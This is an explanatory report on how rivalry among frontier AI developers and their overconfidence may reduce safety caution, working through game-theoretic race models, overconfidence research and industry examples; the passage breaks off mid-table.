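# How competitive rivalry and developer overconfidence affect caution in frontier AI development

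## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Frontier AI developers are the companies and state projects that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems of their time. The risks of their work range from chatbots giving dangerous advice, to systems helping attackers break into computers, to people losing control of a very capable system. The size of these risks depends partly on how careful developers are, and people often give two explanations for why developers might not be careful enough. The first is rivalry, because a developer that stops to test a system, or holds it back, may lose its lead to a competitor. The second is overconfidence, because a developer that thinks too highly of its own judgement, skill or safeguards will see little reason to stop.

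The claim that rivalry reduces caution is popular inside the AI industry. Insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety. Yet competition does not have this effect everywhere. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, and Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask why they do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulators, courts and customers make drug companies bear more of the consequences of their safety failures than AI companies do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise treats the effect of competition on safety as something to establish case by case, since liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable products can all change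 it.

### Who competes, and for what

The research group Epoch AI counts OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as the largest frontier developers in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). All five are American companies or parts of one. In the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and a panel of seven experts grade nine companies on their safety practices, including these five and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. The rivalry also involves the United States and China as countries, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubted that China was racing at all towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking on most or all tasks.

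In this report, a race is a contest in which arriving first, or being ahead, is worth much more than arriving second. Not every contest fits this definition. Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers to a market can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that where this advantage is large, speed is worth less and there is less pressure to compromise on safety. They add that an AI race may have no finish line, in which case the leading company would have to keep defending its lead.

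### What counts as caution

Caution means choices that trade speed, profit or a lead over competitors for lower risk. The definition leaves out results because they depend partly on luck, and even a careful developer can have an accident. Askell and colleagues describe "responsible development" in much the same way, as testing a system's safety while building it, assessing its social effects before release, and being willing to delay a release or abandon a project that falls short. Outsiders can look for evidence of such choices, for example in the time a company spends on testing, the share of its staff and computing power that goes to safety, and the conditions under which it says it would stop.

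Promises are the easiest of these traces to find and the least reliable. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its computing power to a safety team called Superalignment. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that the company never came close to providing that much, and that its leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after the pledge.

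Counting people is an alternative. In the opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimates that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, but any such figure depends on which jobs count as safety. Another alternative is to count publications. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort the titles of companies' research outputs into safety, capabilities and other. The resulting shares are hard to compare across companies because an entry in an index of papers is not equivalent to a post on a company's front page.

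Stopping work is stronger evidence of caution than a written promise to stop, because it is harder to fake. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some model work after finding that its forthcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The strength of a written promise as evidence depends on the conditions attached. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own near a danger threshold, some by making the pause depend on what competitors do.

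All these measures need a comparison, because a company may test for longer when its new system is more dangerous, and a shortage of chips can delay a launch. The claim holds only if a developer acted differently from how it would have acted, facing the same risk, without the rival or without the overconfidence.

### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the rivalry half of the claim precise. Its central idea is the equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own choice, even if the outcome is bad for all of them.

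Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a model for the research organisation RAND that produces both of the games needed here. Two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects risk. The first to develop AGI receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of disaster.

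Let A be 10, B be 2, x be 0.25 and c be 1. If both countries are restrained, each expects 6, halfway between 10 and 2. If only one accelerates, it expects 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − 1 = 7, and its rival expects 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 − 1 = 3. If both accelerate, each expects 6 − 1 = 5. In the table, the first number in each cell is for country 1.

| Low disaster cost (c = 1) | Country 2 restrains | Country 2 races |
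|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 restrains** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Country 1 races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Racing earns a side 7 instead of 6 against a restrained rival, and 5 instead of 3 against a racing one. So both race and get 5 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 6 each.

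Now raise the disaster cost to 3 and leave everything else alone.

| High disaster cost (c = 3) | Country 2 restrains | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 restrains** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Country 1 races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

A country that races against a restrained rival now gets 5, less than the 6 it would get from restraint, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because a country that holds back alone gets 1 instead of 3. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to do the same. Askell and colleagues give a rule for how much trust this requires. If p is the probability that the rival restrains, the expected payoff is 6p + 1(1 − p) from restraint and 5p + 3(1 − p) from racing, so restraint is better only when p is above two thirds. With the payoffs in the first table,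 restraint is not better at any value of p.

One game becomes the other when c equals (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2 with these numbers. The online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* reaches a similar result from different assumptions. It finds that for a decision-maker who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10 percent. Scholars of international relations disagree about which game fits the United States and China.

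The first table also shows why a shared disaster deters less than its size would suggest. When one country breaks mutual restraint, it gains 1 and its rival loses 3. Its better chance of coming first only moves value from its rival to itself. The net loss of 2 comes from the disaster, which takes 1 from each country, and the country that accelerates considers only its own loss. The model also makes the strong assumption that if one country is already racing, a second racer adds no further danger. If a second reckless project does add danger, holding back keeps some of its value even against a rival that is racing.

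The table leaves out most of the people a disaster would hurt. Askell and colleagues expect companies to spend too little on preventing harm to third parties and future generations, who cannot penalise the companies. They add that a company can pay damages only up to the value of what it owns, so once damages exceed that amount, a worse catastrophe costs it nothing more.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

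The word "overconfidence" covers more than one error. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, reviewed the psychological research and found three.

Overestimation is believing that one's ability, control or chance of success is greater than it is. A student who thinks he got five quiz questions right when he got three has overestimated his score. An AI developer would make the same error if it believed its filters stopped 99 in 100 attempts to extract advice on weapons when they stopped 90.

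Overplacement is the mistaken belief that one is better than others. The obvious example in AI is a company that is convinced it is more responsible than its rivals, and so should build advanced AI before they do, when its practices are no safer than theirs.

Overprecision means being more certain of one's beliefs than the evidence justifies. When psychologists ask people for ranges that they are 90 percent sure contain figures such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the true figure less than half the time. A developer would be overprecise if it kept forecasting its next model's hacking skill within a narrow range and the actual skill kept falling outside that range, whether above or below.

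Evidence for one of these errors is not evidence for the others, and the first two often go in opposite directions. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know little about their own performance and even less about anyone else's. Suppose students expect to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it turns out to be very hard and everyone scores 2. A student who senses that it went badly might guess that she scored 3. She knows less about how the others did, so her guess for them stays closer to her original expectation, at 4. She has overestimated her own score and also wrongly placed herself below her classmates. On easy tasks, people tend to underestimate their own scores and place themselves above others.

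Making a very capable AI system safe is a hard task. If the quiz pattern applies to developers, they should overrate their safeguards but underrate themselves relative to their rivals, contrary to the usual picture of laboratories as self-righteous. The pattern may not apply, because companies have commercial reasons to think well of themselves that students taking a quiz do not. Either way, the claim that developers overplace themselves needs separate evidence.

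### Overconfident, or just wrong?

People who argue about AI risk often call a developer overconfident when they mean only that they think the developer is wrong. Critics are right to object to this, because a developer can be wrong without being too certain. Some developers keep building while they wait for evidence because they think nobody can yet know how future systems will behave. That may be a bad policy, but if everyone building AI became less certain, their decisions might hardly change.

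*Overconfidence*, a chapter on the psychology of judgement, notes that people who blame a downfall on overconfidence in hindsight seldom rely on any measurement made beforehand. For example, the finding that most drivers rate themselves above average does not explain a disastrous corporate merger.

To show systematic overconfidence, a researcher must collect estimates that decision-makers gave before the event, compare all of them with the outcomes, including those that went well, and find that the errors lean in the same direction. If a developer gave each of forty releases a 5 percent chance of a serious safeguard failure, about two failures would be expected, and eight would be hard to attribute to chance. To test for overplacement, a researcher must compare developers' rankings of themselves with an outside ranking on the same scale. Testing for overprecision means checking how often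 outcomes fall within the developers' stated ranges.

A single probability is a poor measure of overconfidence. Moore and Healy show that researchers cannot separate overestimation from overprecision if they ask only how sure people are of one answer. Developers also cannot build a track record of predicting the largest risk, humanity's permanent loss of control over AI, because it could happen only once. Researchers can check developers' calibration, the match between their stated probabilities and how often things happen, only on smaller questions, and nobody knows how well the results transfer to the largest risk.

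### Telling the causes apart

Rivalry and overconfidence can each lead a developer to skip safety tests that are worth running. Suppose a round of tests costs 5 and would prevent an accident costing 100. The true chance of the accident is 10 percent, so the tests save 10 on average. An overconfident developer with no rivals puts the chance at 1 percent, expects to save only 1, and skips the tests. A developer in a race estimates the chance correctly but would also lose a lead worth 8 by stopping to test. Its total cost would be 13 for a saving of 10, so it skips the tests too. Better information about the risk would lead the overconfident developer to test, but not the racing one, which already has the right estimate. A binding agreement among rivals would lead the racing developer to test, but would not affect the overconfident one, which has no rivals.

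A developer that is careless without facing a rival is not necessarily overconfident, because outsiders may bear much of the loss. If they bore 60 of the 100, even a well-informed developer with no rival would expect the tests to save it only 4, and would skip them too.

A developer that judges the risks of AI accurately may still take them because of competition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed worse. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The researchers conclude that safety may fail because competition changes the value of taking a risk, and not only because people underestimate the risk. Overconfidence may also reduce caution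 without competition. Askell and colleagues observe that failures of neural networks, the technology behind current AI, are hard to predict, and that a company too sure of its system may spend too little on safety whatever its competitors do.

Real episodes are harder to classify. Days before OpenAI's pause in August 2026, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. The statement alone does not show whether Anthropic judged its measures accurately, overestimated them, or was reluctant to slow down while preparing, like OpenAI, to sell shares to the public. Rivalry does fit a July 2026 statement, reported by Fortune (2026), in which more than 1,200 employees of competing laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown.

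Different kinds of evidence can settle different parts of the claim. A formal model can prove that racing follows from certain assumptions, but observation has to show whether those assumptions hold. Experiments can isolate a cause because the researcher decides who faces a rival, but the stakes are small and the players are rarely AI developers. Surveys and forecasts record beliefs, which can be checked for miscalibration once outcomes are known. Case records show what developers did when the stakes were real, but rivalry, overconfidence and many other factors were usually present at the same time.

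## One-shot models: how rivals come to choose less safety

The countries in the model by Abraham and colleagues could only race or hold back. Real developers can also choose how long to test and which precautions to drop, and other researchers have built models in which safety can take any value from none to complete. In the simplest of these, called one-shot models, each competitor chooses once, without seeing the others' choices. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that competitors in this setup cannot watch a rival or slow down together over time. One-shot models therefore cannot show whether rivals could learn to restrain one another, but they do show how competitors who all understand a danger can still create it.

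### Capability minus safety

Much of the later work starts from a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, x − s, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

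Because a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, going from no precautions to total safety lowers the score by exactly 1 point. A team whose capability is 0.2 above its rival's therefore has a lead equal to a fifth of that reduction.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e, called enmity, measures how much worse this is for the team than winning safely itself. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be high even between teams with no ill feeling, because the loser would be much worse off than the winner.

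### How the second team limits the leader

Suppose two teams know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety s, which means it avoids disaster with probability s. Its success is worth 1 − e to the laggard, so the laggard expects a payoff of (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. To win instead, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of just under s − Δ.

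The laggard has no reason to cut corners as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ,

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e comes to more than 1. With a lead of 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, if the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the laggard could win with a safety of just under 0.3, which is worth more to it than the 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 it would get by losing, so it would cut corners to win. If the leader chooses 0.4, the laggard gets just under 0.2 by winning and exactly 0.2 by losing, so it doesn't cut corners to win. In the top row, losing is worth nothing to the laggard, so it would drop every precaution if that were enough to win. The leader is secure only if it can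 outscore a rival that takes no precautions, which limits its own safety to 0.2.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same solution, with a two-sentence justification in place of the algebra. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reach it as a special case of a more general model. They also work out the laggard's safety, which is (1 − e) times the leader's. In the middle row that makes it 0.2. If the two capabilities are 0.7 and 0.5, both teams then score 0.3 and the leader wins by the narrowest possible margin. One more precaution would hand the race to a team half as safe. (Lower levels can also be equilibria, for example 0.3 for the leader and 0.1 for the laggard, so Δ/e is the safest outcome open to the two teams.)

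Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the laggard's matters in this derivation. Against a rival with an enmity of 1, even a leader that did not care who won would keep its safety down to 0.2, because otherwise someone less careful would win. In this model, a developer could truthfully say that it must stay ahead of less responsible rivals and still run an 80 percent risk of disaster.

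### More teams and more enmity

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. When µ is large, teams differ a lot in capability compared with how much precautions slow them down, so cutting corners seldom changes who wins. As µ shrinks, the winner depends more on how many precautions each team skips. The researchers then compare three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows all of them.

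The first condition shows most clearly why the number of teams matters. All n teams choose the same safety, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth es more to it than losing. But if it wins, it is also more likely, by ε, to cause a disaster. Because it wins only one time in n, this is an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). Adding competitors leaves the gain from lowering safety unchanged but shrinks the expected loss, because each team becomes less likely to be the one whose precautions matter.

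The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster.

| | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. The weak teams are then the ones that cut corners, and the winner among many teams is rarely weak. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent.

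Lower enmity never raises the risk, and companies could lower it by contract. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the Armstrong model a promise by every firm to give away part of its winnings. If each firm pledges half the prize to good causes, and regards money going to those causes as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, enmity falls to 0.625 of its old level. A leader with a lead of 0.2 and a rival whose enmity was 1 can then choose a safety of 0.32 instead of 0.2. If the firms pledge everything, they have nothing left to race for and choose total safety. Bova and colleagues found that firms would often gain by joining the scheme, most of all when the race is dangerous. Enforcement is the weak point, because a company that had just won such a prize might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

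### Does knowing your rival's position make things worse?

The result that attracted notice is that the risk can rise when teams learn each other's capabilities. In the first row of the table, it rises from 33 to 42 percent. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. When all capabilities are public, strong teams also cut corners if a rival is close behind, which happens much more often than all the teams being weak.

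In the last row, where enmity is low and precautions decide most of the race, public knowledge instead lowers the risk from 78 to 67 percent. Armstrong and colleagues say so in the body of the paper, but in their summary they state without qualification that danger increases with knowledge. In the 2016 version, they made the practical lesson depend on whether the results persist in "more realistic models".

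Emery-Xu and colleagues supplied one. In the original model the higher score wins for certain, however small the margin, whereas in real research a weaker team sometimes gets lucky. They therefore made the first team's chance of winning

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)],

where k is a team's capability minus its safety and m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If one team is ahead by 0.2 after subtracting safety, it wins 50 percent of the time when m is 0, 55 percent when m is 1, 77 percent when m is 6 and 98 percent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the Armstrong model.

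Risk usually rises with decisiveness. When luck dominates, dropping a precaution adds almost nothing to a team's chance of winning, so teams choose full safety. The effect of information also depends on decisiveness. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, and safer below that. As luck matters more, two teams that know they are nearly level raise their safety quickly, because cutting corners no longer decides which of them wins. Teams that know only their own strength adjust more slowly.

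The threshold of 6 applies only to that example, and nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low while researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high when a new technology is an iteration of an old one. Frontier AI looks fairly decisive by that test, since each model builds heavily on the last. But that is too weak a basis for keeping capabilities secret, especially because secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to reach agreements.

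The researchers illustrate the information result with historical examples. The Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, hurried to launch its own four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme, and no rival raced to match it. These examples help readers picture the mechanism but do little to test it, because there is only one for each combination of information and gap, and the researchers who built the model chose them.

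### When losers can cause disasters too

Both models assume at first that only the winner's precautions matter. This assumption suits a contest in which the first success ends all other work, but it suits AI less well because the companies in second and third place also train and release powerful systems.

Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed the assumption that only the winner's safety matters, making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. The more weight the loser's safety carries, the higher the risk of disaster. This is partly because each side gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. The loser is also usually the less capable side, and has often sacrificed more safety to catch up. When the race is decisive and both sides' safety counts equally, the danger can approach its maximum even at low enmity.

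In their model, one side's carelessness also makes the other side less careful. They assume that democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding disasters, and find that a democracy takes fewer precautions when its rival is an autocracy than when its rival is another democracy. The same logic would apply to a careful company competing with a reckless one.

A long lead does not necessarily make a race safer if losers also affect the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deploying risky technologies, and in it a laggard that is only moderately hostile uses the technology only if it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high. Under the formula Δ/e, a longer lead always allows more safety because the formula covers only the leader's choice, and in the model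 behind it a desperate laggard always loses.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

In the Armstrong model, each new team brings its own capability, so adding teams also raises total capability. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, separate the effect of more competitors from the effect of more capability by splitting the same pool of resources among more firms. Each firm divides its scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival.

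When the same total of chips and staff is split among more firms, the industry shifts resources from safety to speed. AGI arrives sooner, and the risk of catastrophe when it arrives is higher. The reason is similar to the one in the no-information case above. A firm benefits from its own safety work mainly if it wins, which is less likely with more rivals, while speed still improves its odds.

As the number of firms rises, the risk grows until reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner. The researchers call the number of firms at which this happens the critical market size. Above it, firms still race because each expects to lose more if a rival wins. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, that every firm loses 200 in a catastrophe, and that the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent whoever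 wins. The winner expects 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, while a firm that stays out as a rival builds AGI expects −0.4 × 200 = −80. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, that firms that would suffer the catastrophe anyway "may as well participate".

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with methods from investment theory and calls the mechanism the "cancellation effect". In the example, the expected loss of 80 from catastrophe appears on both sides of the firm's comparison and cancels, leaving only the expected prize of 60. The paper proposes private liability as a remedy, because a penalty that falls only on the firm whose system fails appears on one side of the comparison and does not cancel.

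The cancellation depends on the same strong assumption as the model by Abraham and colleagues, that one more racer adds no danger. If the firm's withdrawal would cut the chance of catastrophe from 40 percent to 10 percent, its expected loss from staying out would be 0.1 × 200 = 20. Entering the race would then be no better than staying out, even if the firm were certain to win. A developer's decision therefore depends heavily on how strongly it believes that "someone else will build it just as dangerously", and that belief can be wrong too.

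Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward. Below the critical market size, it can also lower the risk of catastrophe, because firms spend part of the increase on safety. Above that size, it raises the risk. Restricting the supply of chips could therefore raise the risk in an industry of two or three companies and lower it in a crowded one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The researchers also find benefits from a cautious, publicly funded developer, and from individual firms credibly promising to slow down, since their rivals then slow down too.

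Bueno de Mesquita uses these results to explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while they keep building it. A rule that binds every firm relieves the pressure on each to sacrifice safety, so a firm can want the rule for selfish reasons. This behaviour is consistent in the model, but that does not establish the executives' motive, because a company might also ask for regulation to get rules too expensive for smaller rivals to follow.

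### How much of the speed comes from the contest?

Competing developers have two separate reasons to go too fast. They are racing for a prize, and each bears only part of the danger it adds. The second reason would remain even if arriving first brought no advantage. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to work out how much of the excess speed comes from each.

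In his model, three laboratories each choose a fixed share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up over time and makes each later system less dangerous, so slower development usually lowers the risk. When the laboratories race, they finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research, set to serve their joint interest, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to 4 percent.

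If Gan removes the contest first, more than 90 percent of the difference in catastrophe risk disappears. The order matters because sharing the danger gives more weight to every private gain from speed, including the gain from winning. The contest accounts for an average of 65 percent of the difference across both orders, or 44 percent in a milder scenario where racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe.

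These figures depend heavily on Gan's inputs. He took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half of their computing power on research. The model therefore assumes the speed of the race, and the results show only how the two causes would combine to produce it. If the whole period lasted less than about 13 months, no strength of contest would make laboratories devote half of their computing power to research.

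Gan also finds that restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly slow down in response. This is a reason to be less hopeful about individual commitments than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are. If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, however, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. This is compatible with the danger of public information in the Armstrong model, because a team in that model learns how close its rival is but gains none of the rival's ability. In Gan's model, it receives the findings themselves, which removes the lead that everyone was racing for. Real companies publish late and keep much of their work private, so they get less of this benefit.

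In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), a company's warning about a danger leads to protective measures but may also prompt its rival to speed up. If the measures lower the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points and a faster rival raises it by 5, the warning makes an accident more likely overall whenever the chance that the rival speeds up is above 40 percent.

### Does safety always cost speed?

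In every model so far, safety and speed draw on the same limited resource. In the Armstrong model, adding one point of safety always lowers performance by one point. If some precautions lower performance by less than that, or help a company sell its product, the pressure to drop them is weaker than in the models.

A laboratory can take computing power for safety research from customers instead of from capability research. Gan (2026) compares the two sources in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. At his baseline limit on how much service customers may lose, moving computing power from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in the milder scenario. These results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule he tested that also slows capability research, and the shift does not delay any advance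 in capability.

A company could therefore gain a good deal of safety without falling behind in research. It would still give up sales, though, and if it depends on revenue to buy its next chips, it may fall behind later. Money can also buy only some of the safety in these models, because much of it takes time. A 51 percent chance of catastrophe is far higher than the 4 percent that laboratories reach in Gan's other paper by going slowly.

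### Is there one finish line?

The Armstrong model has a single winner and a single moment of danger, whereas AI companies have so far released one system after another and swapped places. If the company that comes second this year can come first next year, it loses less by being second. Enmity in any one release is then lower, which raises Δ/e and allows more safety. But small risks of disaster can add up over a long series of releases.

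Competition can even lead firms to delay deploying AI. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, studied when firms would deploy a system whose safety is uncertain. Where the first to market gains a large advantage, firms deploy too early, and more so when their systems are technically similar. But a firm may also wait so that it can learn from what goes wrong when its rival deploys first. When this motive dominates, firms deploy later than would maximise their joint profits.

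### What if the competitors are mistaken?

The competitors in the Armstrong model know exactly how much risk each precaution removes, and they still choose an 80 percent chance of disaster. Rivalry alone can therefore produce extreme carelessness, at least in theory. Because these competitors do not misjudge the risk, we cannot use the model to estimate how much of real developers' carelessness comes from overconfidence.

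Some mistaken beliefs intensify the rivalry. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a state might cut corners because it believes its rival considers the race decisive, even if it does not think so itself. They also warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could raise the risk. If companies all believed that the smallest lead would decide an AI race, they would drop precautions. They would do so even if luck mostly decided the outcome and dropping precautions therefore gained them almost nothing.

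## Models in which rivals watch each other and can stop

Real developers see one another's releases and can change course, so a company can slow down on the understanding that its rivals will too, and speed up again if they don't. When asked in January 2026 whether he would favour a pause if every competitor also paused, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why coordination should be hard if each company would prefer it. The answer depends on how long the race lasts, how quickly developers learn what their rivals are doing, and what each developer believes about the other.

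### Short races and long ones

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides a race into rounds. In each round, a developer plays either SAFE, which costs money and moves it forward one step, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and moves it forward more than one step, for example 1.5. Two competing developers also split a small market each round in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a large prize, which they split if they tie. A developer that always plays UNSAFE has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its winnings, and one that plays UNSAFE half the time has half that probability.

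The researchers compare three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and a reciprocal strategy that starts safe and then copies the rival's previous move. They calculate which strategy spreads through a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than assuming that developers work out the best choice.

Suppose the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is 10,000, unsafe play is 1.5 times as fast as safe play, and p is 0.6. The prize is then worth 100 per round of a full-length race, so the small market hardly matters. The table shows a developer's expected prize money per round it plays.

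| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Always unsafe** | 60 | 30 |

Two safe developers split the prize, which is worth 100 per round. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize in two thirds of the time, which is worth 150 per round, but keeps it with a probability of 0.4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the reciprocal strategy does not solve it, because the rival is already half a step ahead when the reciprocator responds to unsafe play. Both then move at the same speed, so the rival still wins the whole prize.

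Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones whenever p is above 0.33, but safe play spreads through the population only when p is above 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between these values the dilemma zone, where developers end up unsafe although they would all earn more if they all played safe. Part of this zone is an assurance game. At a p of 0.7, safe play is the best reply to a safe rival, earning 50 rather than the 45 from unsafe play. But it earns nothing against an unsafe rival, and the population drifts towards unsafe play.

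In a race of a million rounds, the same prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so the market, worth 4 per round in the researchers' example, matters much more. If safety costs 1 per round, two safe developers earn 1 each. Suppose p is 0.55 and nobody is caught playing unsafe. Against a rival that is always safe, an unsafe developer takes 2.4 of the 4 and expects to keep 1.08, which is more than it would earn by playing safe. Against a reciprocator, it takes only 2 per round from the second round onwards and expects to keep 0.9, which is less than it would earn by playing safe. Reciprocity works in a long race because an unsafe developer makes most of its earnings after its rival has seen it play unsafe and can respond.

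Han and colleagues also conclude that some long races call for more risk-taking, because developers play safe even when they would earn more on average if they all played unsafe. This conclusion depends on measuring welfare by the competitors' average earnings. They also test a case where a disaster hurts other developers in the race, but they leave out harm to people outside it. If those people bear much of the harm, the competitors' earnings are a poor guide to how much risk to allow.

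More competitors make the dilemma zone larger, because a single unsafe developer can win the prize from a group of safe ones. The pattern of competition also matters. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) finds that unsafe play becomes much rarer when a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few, but hardly changes when every developer has the same number of competitors. The handful of companies at the frontier all compete with one another, so they look more like the second case.

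### When stopping is permanent

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A disaster would end all profits for both firms. Its hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that it happens if it has not happened already, depends on how advanced the leading technology is. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over, and they keep earning from what they have built.

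A firm gains from continuing as long as the growth rate of its profit exceeds the hazard rate of losing that profit, so the result depends on what the firm counts as profit growth. In one of the paper's examples, if time is measured in years, better technology raises the profit available to a firm by 30 percent a year. If its rival stands still, the firm also gains market share, which adds another 50 percent a year when the two start level. The hazard begins at 0.2 a year and grows at 40 percent a year.

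If the firms could agree on when to stop, they would ignore the 50 percent, because neither gains market share when both advance together, and would stop when the hazard reached 0.3. Without an agreement, each firm counts the full 80 percent and may continue until the hazard reaches 0.8.

| Who decides | Years of development | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms by agreement | 1.0 | 22% |
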